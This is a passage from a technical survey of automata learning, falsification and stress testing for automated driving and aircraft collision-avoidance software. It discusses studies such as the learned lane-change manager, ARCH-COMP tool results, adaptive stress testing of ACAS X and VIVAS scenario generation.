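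This model predicts that a "done" signal during the wait for a gap would also switch the indicator off, but the real manager leaves it on. More recordings of normal driving would not correct the mistake, because the signal does not normally arrive before the lane change begins. L* tried this input in its first table. The case could matter if a faulty sensor sent the signal too early.

The type of data limits what passive learning can infer. RPNI uses both sequences that the system accepts and sequences that it rejects, and the rejected ones prevent it from merging the wrong states. ALERGIA needs only observed sequences. It counts how often each one occurs, merges states whose frequencies are statistically compatible, and produces a machine with a probability for each transition. It is therefore suitable for records of what happened, but an event missing from the data may be impossible or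 just rare.

State merging may not produce the smallest machine that fits the recordings. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) presents an active method for finding the smallest machine that accepts one set of sequences and rejects another, with no restriction on the rest. The method solved 1,805 of 1,900 benchmark problems within 200 seconds each, while an earlier method based on L* solved 1,073. The problems were based on random machines with 4 to 23 states.

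Recordings can also correct an actively learned model after the system is in service. In the process that Frohme and colleagues built with LearnLib, a monitor compares the running system with the model and returns any mismatch to the learning algorithm as a counterexample. A counterexample may cover days of operation, so they chose the TTT algorithm, which handles very long sequences. Such a monitor could detect the fault in the lane-change manager that stops responding after a thousand lane changes, but only after the fault had occurred in use.

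## What has automata learning achieved on driving and flight software?

The three-state lane-change manager from the previous section has a real counterpart in the Lateral State Manager, part of an automated driving system under development. Selvaraj and colleagues, from the driving-software company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, learned a model of it in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software* (2022). The article extends a case study they published in 2020.

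A planner sends the manager a request for a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or no change. The manager tracks how far the change has progressed and sends commands to a path planner. The manager's code is a state machine with seven states, written in MATLAB.

### Learning a real lane-change manager

The manager calls ten functions in other parts of the software to determine whether to change state. The team replaced each call with a yes-or-no input that the learning algorithm could set freely. Where the original code changed state if two functions both returned "true", the new version does so if the two corresponding inputs are both "true".

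Each letter of the alphabet is one combination of all the inputs. Three possible requests and ten yes-or-no inputs give 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 letters, but half of these can never have an effect. The team tried several alphabets and two algorithms:

| Alphabet | Letters | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations that can have an effect | 1,536 | L* | Ran out of memory; the longest attempt made about 500,000 membership queries in 13 hours |
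| The same | 1,536 | Modular Plant Learner | Complete model in 68 seconds |
| Ten yes-or-no inputs merged into six | 192 | L* | Ran out of memory |
| Six merged into two | 12 | L* | Complete model |
| One letter for each value of each input | 23 | Both | No complete model |

L* also ran out of memory when Selvaraj and colleagues switched to LearnLib, so their own implementation was not the cause. They estimated that L* would need about 330,000 membership queries, but it had already made more than that. Its last hypothesis had eight states, although the finished model has six and an L* hypothesis should never have more states than the smallest correct model. They do not explain the extra states.

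The Modular Plant Learner reads and sets the program's own variables, so it is not a black-box method. It can put the manager into any state it has found and try every letter from there, whereas L* has to infer the state from outputs. The resulting model had 37 states and 687 transitions. Merging states with the same future behaviour reduced it to six states and 114 transitions. The manager itself has seven states, but two of them behave identically and were merged.

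To reach 12 letters, the team studied the code and found that its decisions used only four combinations of the six remaining inputs. Black-box learning is supposed to make such knowledge of the code unnecessary, and a mistake at this step would remove real behaviour from the model. The 23-letter alphabet failed for a different reason. If each letter changes only one input, the model's states must also encode the current values of all the others, which can mean up to 3,072 combinations for each state of the manager.

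The learned model reproduced a bug the engineers already knew about. This matters because a model checker can only find faults that are present in the model. The team found no new bugs. They did not check the model against formal requirements, because the manager had only a few informal ones. They compared the model with the code through simulation and visual inspection, and called this validation "rather superficial".

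Several obstacles hinder regular industrial use of automata learning. Engineers must connect the learning tool to their production code and manually replace the calls to other modules. Data shared between modules would make it harder to learn the planner and the manager together. Driving software also changes often, so the process would have to run again after each change with little manual work.

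### Looking for violations without a complete model

Black-box checking, also called learning-based testing, can find a violation before the model is complete. In work cited by Shijubo and colleagues, Khosrowjerdi and Meinke applied it in 2018 to autonomous systems with requirements about both space and time. Vehicle platoons, in which several vehicles follow one another closely under automatic control, need such requirements. For example, a minimum gap has to hold at every moment while the leader brakes. Platoons are also harder to learn than single vehicles because the number of states grows rapidly with each vehicle added, as it does with aircraft.

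*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) introduced FalCAuN, a black-box checking tool for control systems with continuous signals, and a new way to search for differences between the hypothesis and the system. FalCAuN scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement. If the speed must stay below 120, a run that peaks at 118 scores 2 and one that peaks at 90 scores 30. FalCAuN then changes and recombines the input sequences with the lowest scores. It starts this search only when the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, so an input that makes the system break the requirement also reveals an error in the hypothesis.

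Engineers can check several requirements on one learned model. If they do not yet know the exact speed limit they want to test, for example, they can check six on the same model.

Shijubo and colleagues tested FalCAuN on a model of an automatic transmission built in Simulink, a block-diagram tool for designing control systems. They compared the original FalCAuN with their own version, which also checks stricter requirements. The input alphabet had four letters because the throttle was either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325. Each letter lasted one second and each run less than 30 seconds, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences of the maximum length. They ran each search 50 times, with a limit of four hours.

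| Requirement | Original: average time and simulations | With stricter requirements: average time and simulations | Timeouts, original / stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 100 for 26 seconds, or is above 75 at second 28 | 26.7 min; 9,471 | 19.3 min; 6,665 | 0 / 0 |
| If engine rotation reaches 4,770, it is above 600 one second later | 78.7 min; 27,363 | 54.9 min; 19,066 | 13 / 5 |
| If engine rotation reaches 4,775 below fourth gear, the car is in fourth gear within two seconds | 17.4 min; 6,306 | 16.4 min; 6,069 | 1 / 1 |
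| The car is in third or fourth gear, or stays in first until its speed exceeds 30 | 7.5 min; 2,324 | 2.5 min; 957 | 0 / 0 |
| Within three seconds, engine rotation falls below 4,000 or speed exceeds 100 | 5.2 min; 2,003 | 4.9 min; 1,785 | 0 / 0 |

The averages evidently leave out the searches that timed out, because five searches of 240 minutes among 50 would produce a much larger spread than the 42 minutes reported for the second requirement. The average search for that requirement therefore takes longer than the table shows.

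The transmission model is a standard benchmark rather than a commercial product, and every requirement in the table can be violated. The experiment therefore measures how quickly FalCAuN finds existing violations. Each simulation took about a sixth of a second. At ten seconds per run in a driving simulator, the 19,066 simulations for the second requirement would take 53 hours. The four-letter alphabet would still miss a violation that occurs only at half throttle.

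### Learning an autopilot's behaviour from simulated flights

In the University of Ottawa thesis *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, Faghihi (2026) used passive learning to model an autopilot from a fixed set of simulated flights. Active learning would have needed a complete flight simulation for every query. The thesis adapts MELA, a method that other researchers developed for a network security system.

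The autopilot controls a Simulink model of a single-engine propeller aircraft. Each flight lasts 25 seconds and starts at 7,220 feet, with a target altitude of 7,100, 7,180, 7,260 or 7,300 feet. The inputs stay constant during each third of the flight. Faghihi ran 2,000 flights for each target and formed four data sets, each with one target above the starting altitude and one below. At each step, the aircraft's altitude relative to the target determines which of four labels the learned machine has to predict: certain fail, boundary fail, boundary pass or certain pass.

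The inputs are numbers, so MELA first has to turn them into letters. A random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees, identified the pitch wheel, the throttle and the target altitude as the best predictors of the label. Decision trees then divided each input's range at the points that best separated the labels. In one example, the throttle boundaries were 0.33 and 0.48. The manual baseline instead divided each range into three equal parts, with throttle boundaries at 0.33 and 0.66. A throttle setting of 0.5 is therefore "high" under MELA's boundaries but "medium" under the baseline's.

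The labels still overlap a great deal after this division. On the common Gini measure, purity ranges from 0.25 for a group with equal shares of all four labels to 1 for a group with only one label. The six groups in Faghihi's example range from 0.26 to 0.54.

Faghihi learned 24 models with MELA and 24 with the manual ranges, using different data sets and combinations of inputs. The MELA models had 20 to 75 states and alphabets of 7 to 20 letters. On average, they had 14.7% fewer states and 8.5% fewer transitions than the manual ones, which the thesis combines into a reduction of 11.6%. However, two MELA models had as many states as their manual counterparts, and one had more.

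Faghihi measured accuracy as agreement with simulated flights kept out of the learning data, 20 for each data set. The average score was 93.7 with MELA and 75.2 with the manual ranges, so the reported improvement of 18.5% is a difference in percentage points. The thesis defines the score as the number of flights the model accepts, but averages such as 96.07 over 20 flights cannot be simple counts, so a flight can apparently count in part. A high score means that the model predicts the simulator well, not that the autopilot flies well.

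To check the autopilot's altitude control, Faghihi wrote temporal-logic queries with a placeholder X for the control settings, such as "always (if the controls are set to X and the state is boundary fail, the next state is boundary pass)". A program replaces X with different settings, such as a high pitch wheel and medium throttle during a climb, and reports whether each formula holds. Each query has a strict version, which requires the aircraft to move to the next state, and a looser one, which also allows it to stay in its current state.

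| Version | Holds | Violated | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or move one state | 81 | 0 | 63 |
| Move one state | 49 | 31 | 64 |

A step lasts 0.025 seconds, in which an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet a minute gains less than half a foot. The strict version therefore often requires more than the aircraft can do in one step. Faghihi traced the violations back to the simulation logs, found no defect in the autopilot, and attributed them to the sampling step and the aircraft's slow response. This explanation fits long climbs best. It is weaker for the ten of the 31 violations that occurred in descents, because Faghihi describes the response to a descent command as almost immediate.

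In the vacuous cases, the situation in the query never occurred in the learning data. To keep the models small, Faghihi selected only enough flights to cover the different transitions. More than 40% of the queries therefore provide no evidence about the autopilot, much as property P3 was vacuously true in the AutoResolver tests.

### Car-following learned from human drivers

A learned state machine can also control a vehicle itself. Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, studied a controller that imitates how people follow another car on a highway. A clustering algorithm sorted measurements of the gap, the relative speed and the follower's own speed into ten groups, which became the ten letters of the alphabet. A passive learning algorithm then built a state machine that also takes account of the time between letters.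 Groups of its states form driving modes, each with its own version of this equation:

acceleration = C₁Δv + C₂(Δx − D)

Here Δv is the leader's speed minus the follower's, Δx is the gap between the cars, and D is the follower's target gap at its current speed. The constants C₁ and C₂ determine how strongly the follower reacts.

The researchers translated the controller into a 1,500-line model for SpaceEx, a program that calculates every combination of positions and speeds the two cars could reach. In the model, the lead car could brake at any moment, at up to 4 m/s². SpaceEx could not rule out a collision in either highway or city traffic. This alone does not prove that a crash is possible, because SpaceEx overestimates what the cars can reach, but the equation shows how one could happen. The single-mode version brakes at 1.68 m/s² at most. From 33 m/s (about 120 km/h), it would need at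 least 324 metres to stop, but the radar in the model detects cars only up to 150 metres away. The human data contained no emergency braking for the controller to imitate.

Lin and colleagues then added a state in which the car brakes fully if it would reach the leader's current position in less than a set time, such as two seconds. They used SpaceEx to prove that the controller with this rule avoids collisions in both settings. The rule also made a following car safe when its acceleration was otherwise random, so the safety comes from the handwritten rule, while the learned part makes the car drive more like a person. With the rule in place, the controller's error in reproducing human driving was 0.104, compared with 0.139 for a conventional controller and 0.241 for a neural network.

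The proof does not cover a stationary car ahead, because the lead car never drives slower than 22 m/s on the highway or 3 m/s in the city. Where the human data contained no example of what to do next, the researchers sent the machine back to its initial state, so its behaviour in those situations comes from their choice, not from human drivers.

### Short descriptions of failing inputs

Engineers who find an input sequence that causes a failure still don't know which parts of it matter. Suppose a lane-change manager fails whenever a second request arrives during a lane change. An automaton that accepts exactly the failing tests must also include every condition for a valid test, such as switching on the lane-change function first. The engineers already know these conditions, and including them hides the cause.

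In *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description*, Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) learn a machine that must accept all failing tests and reject all passing ones, but may accept or reject invalid sequences. In a lane-change example, the machine only needs to detect a request followed by another before the lane change ends. The L* algorithm first learns a machine that sorts sequences into "fail", "pass" and "don't care". The passive algorithm RPNI then finds a small machine that is consistent with the first two groups. A variant also accepts passing sequences that are certain to fail later, which can point to the faulty action before the error becomes visible.

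The team tested the method on 27 control programs for lithography machines, which make computer chips. The alphabets had 10 to 25 letters after the team removed some that were irrelevant to the failure. Automata for the exact set of failing tests had 7 to 37 states, while the shorter descriptions had 2 to 9. Learning took between 47 seconds and seven hours. In other versions of the experiment, learning exceeded the ten-hour limit or ran out of memory on a few programs.

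A model checker had already found all these failures, so the experiment tested how well the method describes faults, not how well it finds them. Yaacov and colleagues have not yet studied whether the descriptions help engineers. The descriptions can be wrong because the team compared the first machine with the program using random tests, which can miss differences between the two.

### From decision logic to a complete driver

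Automata learning works best on software, such as lane-change logic, that has a few distinct modes and inputs already reduced to a short list. The learned lane-change manager receives yes-or-no answers, not the sensor data behind them. If perception misses a car and reports a free gap, the model can correctly predict that the manager will start a lane change, and every check of the manager will still pass.

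None of these studies uses automata learning to model perception or a complete machine-learned driver. Lin and colleagues come closest to modeling such a driver, but their controller receives exact distances and speeds, stays in one lane and reacts to a single car.

L* is still far from handling camera images as inputs. It ran out of memory with 192 letters, and there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible black-and-white images of just 8 by 8 pixels. Engineers could group images into a few letters, such as "pedestrian ahead" and "road clear", but they would need a reliable way to recognise what each image shows, which is the task of the perception software they want to test. In a simulator, they can avoid this problem by choosing the scene first and generating the image from it. The learned model then covers only the scenes they chose, and two images with the same letter may still produce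 different outputs from the perception software. Because L* needs repeatable outputs, the letters would have to distinguish every visual detail that changes the result.

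## How do search methods find inputs that cause failures?

Automata learning needs a short list of possible inputs, but falsification, the search for a violation, can work directly with numbers such as gaps, speeds and throttle settings. A falsification tool runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses that measurement to choose the next inputs.

### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for measured quantities, with time limits on its operators. The robustness of an STL formula is a number that a program calculates from a recorded run. It is positive if the property held and negative if it failed, and its size shows by how much. Written as ρ(φ, t) for a formula φ at time t, it follows these rules:

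| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ, from a to b seconds ahead | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b seconds ahead | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |

"If φ then ψ" means the same as "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).

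Suppose a car has to stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front, and a simulation records the gap once a second.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 30 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Gap minus 10 | 20 | 12 | 5 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 8 |

The rule "always (gap above 10 metres)" has a robustness of −2, the smallest number in the bottom row, which means the car broke the rule by two metres.

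A more lenient rule might allow a short gap if the car corrects it within two seconds: "always, from second 0 to second 4 (eventually, within two seconds, gap above 10 metres)". For each second from 0 to 4, the program takes the largest margin between that second and two seconds later. This gives 20, 12, 5, 2 and 8 metres. The car satisfied the lenient rule by the smallest of these, 2 metres.

A second rule might forbid braking harder than 3.5 m/s². If the hardest braking in the run was 3.0 m/s², this rule has a robustness of 0.5. Joining it to the lenient gap rule with "and" gives the smaller of their two robustness values, 0.5, while "or" gives the larger, 2. The calculation compares metres directly with metres per second squared, which can mislead a search.

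### The falsification loop

A typical tool repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for the scenario's parameters.
2. Simulate the system with these values.
3. Compute the robustness of the requirement.
4. Stop if the robustness is negative. Otherwise, use the results so far to choose the next values.

*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese, 2021) applied this loop to an adaptive cruise controller, which follows the car ahead at a set time gap. The parameters were the follower's initial speed, the initial gap, and the front car's acceleration in five successive segments of a 30-second drive. After each run, a learning program received a reward of exp(−ρ), which is higher when the robustness ρ is lower.

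Such a program can earn a high reward by starting the cars so close together that no controller could prevent a crash. In this study, the follower could brake at 3.5 m/s² and the front car at about 7.9 m/s². From 30 m/s (108 km/h), the follower needs about 129 metres to stop and the front car about 57, so the follower must start at least 71 metres behind. When the program proposed a start that made a crash unavoidable, the researchers moved it to the nearest one where a crash could be avoided.

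Learning alone and optimisation on a simplified model both found the obvious failure, in which the front car immediately brakes fully. Combining the two methods revealed a less obvious failure, with a larger violation and a collision after about 16 seconds. These results cover only one controller, and a larger violation is not necessarily more likely to occur.

### Choosing the next test

Random sampling chooses inputs without using earlier results. It is simple and can run many simulations in parallel, but it rarely finds failures that occur in only a tiny part of the input space.

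Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of robustness from the runs so far. For each untested input, the model gives a predicted robustness μ and an uncertainty σ. One common rule picks the input with the lowest μ − kσ, where k sets the weight given to uncertainty. With k = 1, an input with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 1, so it is tested before an input with a prediction of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 2. The method suits slow simulations because it uses extra computation to reduce the number of runs.

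Evolutionary methods test a group of inputs, keep those with the lowest robustness, and vary them to create the next group. They don't need a model of how robustness depends on the input, but they can get stuck on an input that has lower robustness than similar inputs but not the lowest overall.

Reinforcement learning can choose inputs during a run, based on the situation at each step. For example, it can choose whether the front car should brake. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead towards a failure. This helps when a failure depends on a sequence of well-timed actions, but the learning can require many simulations.

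### When robustness misleads the search

All the methods except random sampling need robustness to change as they get closer to a failure, but sometimes it stays the same. If the cars in a test start 12 metres apart and the gap then grows, the rule "always (gap above 10 metres)" has a robustness of 2. It remains 2 whether the gap later shrinks to 40 metres or to 13, because robustness depends only on the smallest gap. Rules about gears cause a similar problem, since many different throttle settings produce the same gear changes.

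Badly scaled quantities can also hide a search's progress. One benchmark rule for an automatic transmission requires speed to stay below 50 for the first eight seconds if engine rotation stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers: peak rotation minus 3,000, and 50 minus the peak speed in those eight seconds.

Suppose rotation peaks at 3,400 in two runs, while speed peaks at 30 in the first and 55 in the second. Both runs have a robustness of 400, although the second has already exceeded the speed limit. Robustness therefore guides the search only toward lower engine rotation, which may also slow the car and move it away from a violation. Dividing rotation by 5,000 and speed by 100 gives the runs robustness values of 0.20 and 0.08, so the second now ranks as closer to a violation.

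The tool ForeSee avoids comparing such quantities. It picks one part of the formula, uses an evolutionary method to search for inputs that violate it, and learns from the results which part to choose next.

### The ARCH-COMP competitions

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems combining software with physical motion. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a falsification contest with seven tools and about 30 requirements. The models included an automatic transmission, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. Each tool searched ten times per requirement, using at most 1,500 simulations per search.

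Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) kept the same benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. FReaK, which searches a simplified model it fits to earlier simulations, was no longer included. The two new tools were CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs.

The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations. FReaK's results are from 2025, and the others are from the 2026 report. All the searches used input signals that stay constant between fixed times.

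| Requirement | Random | Bayesian (ConBO-LS) | Evolutionary (ForeSee) | CRLFal | FReaK | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5; 1,132 | 8; 473 | 10; 31 | 10; 5 | 10; 1 |
| AT54: after a shift into fourth gear, the car stays there for 2.5 seconds | 10; 48 | 10; 37 | 10; 40 | 10; 23 | 10; 103 | 10; 161 |
| AT6b: the rule on engine rotation and speed above | 10; 472 | 6; 782 | 10; 252 | 10; 53 | 10; 17 | 9; 317 |
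| CC2: the gap between the last two cars repeatedly reaches 15 | 10; 12 | 10; 15 | 0 | 10; 4 | 10; 3 | 10; 1 |
| CC4: that gap repeatedly stays at 8 or more for five seconds | 0 | 1; 1,387 | 8; 523 | 8; 44 | 10; 1,350 | No result |
| CC5: a rule linking the gaps at both ends of the line | 10; 37 | 10; 32 | 10; 52 | 10; 5 | 10; 48 | 7; 251 |

Neither report identifies a best tool. ForeSee found no failing input in any of its ten searches on CC2, although random sampling found one after only 12 simulations on average. On the gear rule AT54, where robustness does little to guide the search, random sampling did about as well as the Bayesian and evolutionary tools.

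GPT-5's first proposed input violated AT1 every time. Its prompt contained the requirement and the original signal names, and knowing what a throttle does is enough to suggest full throttle without braking. The transmission benchmark dates from 2015, so it may also have been in GPT-5's training data. On AT54 and CC5, where the failing input is less obvious, GPT-5 needed more simulations than random sampling.

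The averages are not fully comparable. They are supposed to leave out failed searches, but ConBO-LS succeeded only once on CC4, and its average was 1,387 simulations while its median was 1,500, so its team evidently counted each failed search as 1,500 simulations. ConBO-LS also spread one budget across all the requirements of a model. FReaK averaged 1,724 simulations on another car-following rule, above the limit. Some teams tuned their tools separately for each requirement, and all teams ran their tools on their own computers.

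The organisers also re-simulated the reported inputs to check that they were allowed and really broke the requirement. These checks revealed several kinds of disagreement:

- FalCAuN, the black-box checking tool, looks at signals only at intervals. Some of its violations disappeared when the validator also considered the moments in between.
- One model requires a throttle angle below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs obeyed this limit, but the results file rounded some of them to exactly 61.2, so the validator rejected them.
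- On a model with a neural network controller, the validator rejected several violations that a manual check confirmed. The organisers had no time to find the cause, and the validator's developer had not taken part that year.

### Searching for likely failures

A failure with low robustness can still be unrealistic. For example, a driver could always swerve into oncoming traffic at the last moment, but a car maker learns little from a crash that no software could prevent. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) used it on prototypes of the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

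The method needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as how pilots change speed or direction. If x is the disturbance and s the state of the simulation, the search receives these rewards:

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If a path to a collision has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, its probability is 0.025. The search ranks it above a path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.008. If the bonus for reaching a failure is large enough, the search looks first for any failure and then for a more likely one.

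The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read or set, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. The same starting number, or seed, always produces the same random choices, so a list of seeds defines a whole encounter, and replaying part of the list returns the simulation to an earlier moment. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, arranges these lists in a tree, revisits promising branches more often, and completes each new branch with random seeds.

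Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. The starting positions were likely to lead to a collision, and the search then chose unfavourable pilot behaviour, so this result is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters from the same statistical traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS.

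In several of the 18 encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the reversal came too late. In other encounters, a pilot at first manoeuvred against the advice.

The team judged one collision, which combined a fast turn with a steep descent, very unlikely in practice, but its probability density in the traffic model was 12 times higher than that of one of the altitude-crossing cases. How well the search identifies the likeliest failures therefore depends on how well the model represents real pilots.

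Lee and colleagues also developed a version that compares two systems. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards encounters in which only the system under test fails, such as those where ACAS X fails but TCAS does not.

Researchers soon applied adaptive stress testing to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for inconsistencies in predicted flight paths that found more failures, and likelier ones, than the baseline methods did.

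### Testing a learned separation policy

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) tested a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by advising them to speed up or slow down. In each simulation, 30 aircraft flew along two crossing routes. The network controlled most of them, while a second network controlled one, two or five test aircraft to bring them close to others. The table shows the average number of aircraft that lost separation per simulation, over 200 simulations.

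| Test aircraft | Trained to cause failures | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

With five test aircraft, training made almost no difference. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because the separation network could change only speed and no aircraft could leave its route.

The team also used Bayesian optimisation to search for unsuitable speed limits, this time with the separation network controlling every aircraft. The minimum and maximum speeds it found led to an average of 5.4 aircraft losing separation, compared with 2.6 for the worst limits found by random sampling. Combining different minimum speeds with uncooperative aircraft raised the average to 7.0.

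Guo and colleagues call their method adaptive stress testing, but its reward depends only on the distance to the nearest aircraft and has no term for probability. Their results therefore show that the separation network can fail, but not which failures are most likely.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

The search found no collision in 82 of the 100 ACAS X encounters. Lee and colleagues note that, in each of those 82, either no collision was possible from the starting position or the search missed one.

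Random sampling can put an upper limit on how common violations are, even when it finds none. If 1,500 random inputs all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.2% of inputs cause a violation, because at a rate of 0.2% the chance of missing every time would be 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. The percentage applies to inputs as the tester sampled them, not to situations on the road. On AT1, none of the ten random searches found a violation, which lowers the limit to about 0.02%, but FReaK found one after only five simulations on average.

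This calculation does not work for guided searches, because each input depends on earlier results. Part-X, another tool in ARCH-COMP, tries to give a similar limit by dividing the input space into regions and estimating the robustness in each. It found no violation of a first-gear rule and gave an upper limit of zero for the share of violating inputs. But FReaK found a violation of the same rule in all ten of its searches, after nine simulations on average.

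Different inputs may explain this case, since each team could choose the shape of its signals in that part of the contest. But Part-X also gave an upper limit of zero for a car-following rule even though nine of its ten searches had found a violation of that rule. Its limits are therefore not reliable evidence of safety. No tool found a violation of the rule for SB2, one of the synthetic models, in either year, and the results do not show whether one exists.

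### Unreliable simulators and invalid failures

A falsification tool normally runs each input once and uses that result. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Aliashrafi Jodat (2026) ran each input ten times and called a test flaky if the verdict varied. She used 100 random inputs for a network system and 200 for each of the other systems.

| System | Flaky tests |
|---|---|
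| Aircraft autopilot | 0% |
| Driving software on a single road | 1.5% |
| Network traffic control | 11% |
| Neural network driver on a single road | 33% |
| Driving software in a town, four requirements | 21%, 64%, 70% and 79% |

The autopilot model gave consistent results because its developers had fixed the random seeds for wind and turbulence. In the driving tests, small timing differences between the simulator and the software can change which images the software receives. In the town, traffic lights and other vehicles add more variation.

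Ten runs can still miss flakiness, since an input that causes a failure 5% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing all ten. Flakiness also distorts the search, because a tool that keeps the input with the lowest robustness may keep one that scored low only because of an unlucky run. Repeating each test reduces this problem but leaves fewer simulations for new inputs.

Other failures are repeatable but invalid. Aliashrafi Jodat gives the example of an autopilot that fails to climb because the test supplies too little engine power. Conversely, a test that never switches the autopilot on satisfies the climb requirement vacuously.

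She used machine learning to derive rules that recognise such inputs before a simulation starts. With the best method, training on flaky results changed the rules' accuracy by only about 4% on average. Of the high-confidence rules, 80% matched a condition described in technical documents or earlier studies, and another 8.7% partly matched one. But these rules predicted the correct verdict only 89% of the time, so using them to skip simulations could hide a real failure.

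## How are driving tests derived from a formal model?

A formal model of traffic can supply the design of a test scenario by specifying which vehicles take part, what they do and in what order. Falsification tools, by contrast, tune the numbers in a scenario that an engineer has already designed. A formal model can also help establish that a test is fair, meaning that a crash would be due to a fault in the driving software and not to a situation in which a crash was unavoidable.

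### Scenarios from a model checker

VIVAS is a testing framework that began in a project funded by the European Space Agency. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) applies it to motorway driving. The paper's abstract model has three cars on three lanes and advances in one-second steps. The tested car stays in the middle lane, cruises at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and brakes if it would otherwise hit a car ahead. The other two may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, as long as no cars collide.

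The coverage criterion concerns where these two cars are relative to the tested car. The tested car is at the centre of an imaginary three-by-three grid, so each of the other two can be in one of eight cells, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 arrangements. An abstract scenario is one arrangement followed later by another, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 scenarios. The team selected 144 of them and used symmetry to avoid near-duplicates. But swapping the two cars and mirroring left and right can reduce the number only to about a thousand, so the final selection depends largely on the team's judgement of which situations are interesting.

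As in the earlier TSAFE example, each test comes from a model checker's counterexample to a false claim:

never (arrangement A, and at some later step arrangement B).

The counterexample is a second-by-second plan that brings the cars into arrangement A and then into B without a collision. The model checker found a plan for each of the 144 scenarios, although two took more than 1,000 seconds each.

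VIVAS then translates each plan into instructions for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, such as "drive straight at 3 m/s for 2.6 metres, then change lanes to the left". It runs each plan in four combinations of weather and light, with the other two cars starting four metres behind the tested car, level with it or four metres ahead. Testing one driving program takes 1,728 runs of five to ten minutes each, or six to twelve days in total.

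After each run, a monitor checks whether the tested car hit a car in front and whether it reached its goal 200 metres down the road. The monitor also checks whether the other cars reached both arrangements in the right order, and only runs that pass this check count towards coverage.

Goyal and colleagues tested four of the top six programs in a public CARLA ranking. All four use machine learning to plan a path from camera images, and some also use laser measurements.

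| Program | Runs that matched their scenario | Scenarios matched at least once (of 144) | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the goal | Scenarios with a crash in a matching run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 816 | 90 | 253 | 229 | 32 |
| TCP | 235 | 64 | 19 | 1,020 | 1 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 610 | 86 | 228 | 230 | 24 |
| LAV | 231 | 35 | 222 | 743 | 5 |

TCP crashed least because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane. A monitor that checked only for crashes would therefore have ranked it first, even though it missed its goal in 59% of runs.

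In one crash, on a rainy night, a car from the left lane moved in ahead of InterFuser while a second car cut in from the right at close range. InterFuser kept the throttle at 75% even though the second car was already in its lane, and braked only after the impact. The same plan caused no crash in the other three weather conditions.

Coverage is complete in the abstract model but at most 62.5% (90 of 144) in the simulator. The scripted cars follow a fixed plan, so they end up in the wrong cells if the tested car drives slightly faster or slower than the model predicts. Coverage is therefore lower for a driving program that often stops.

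The plans are also collision-free only in the abstract model, where cars accelerate at no more than 5.6 m/s². Some cars in CARLA reach 12 m/s². InterFuser had 160 of its 253 crashes, and TF++ WP Ensemble 195 of its 228, when the other cars started four metres behind, because those cars then cut in more closely. Goyal and colleagues did not determine how many of these crashes a better driver could have avoided.

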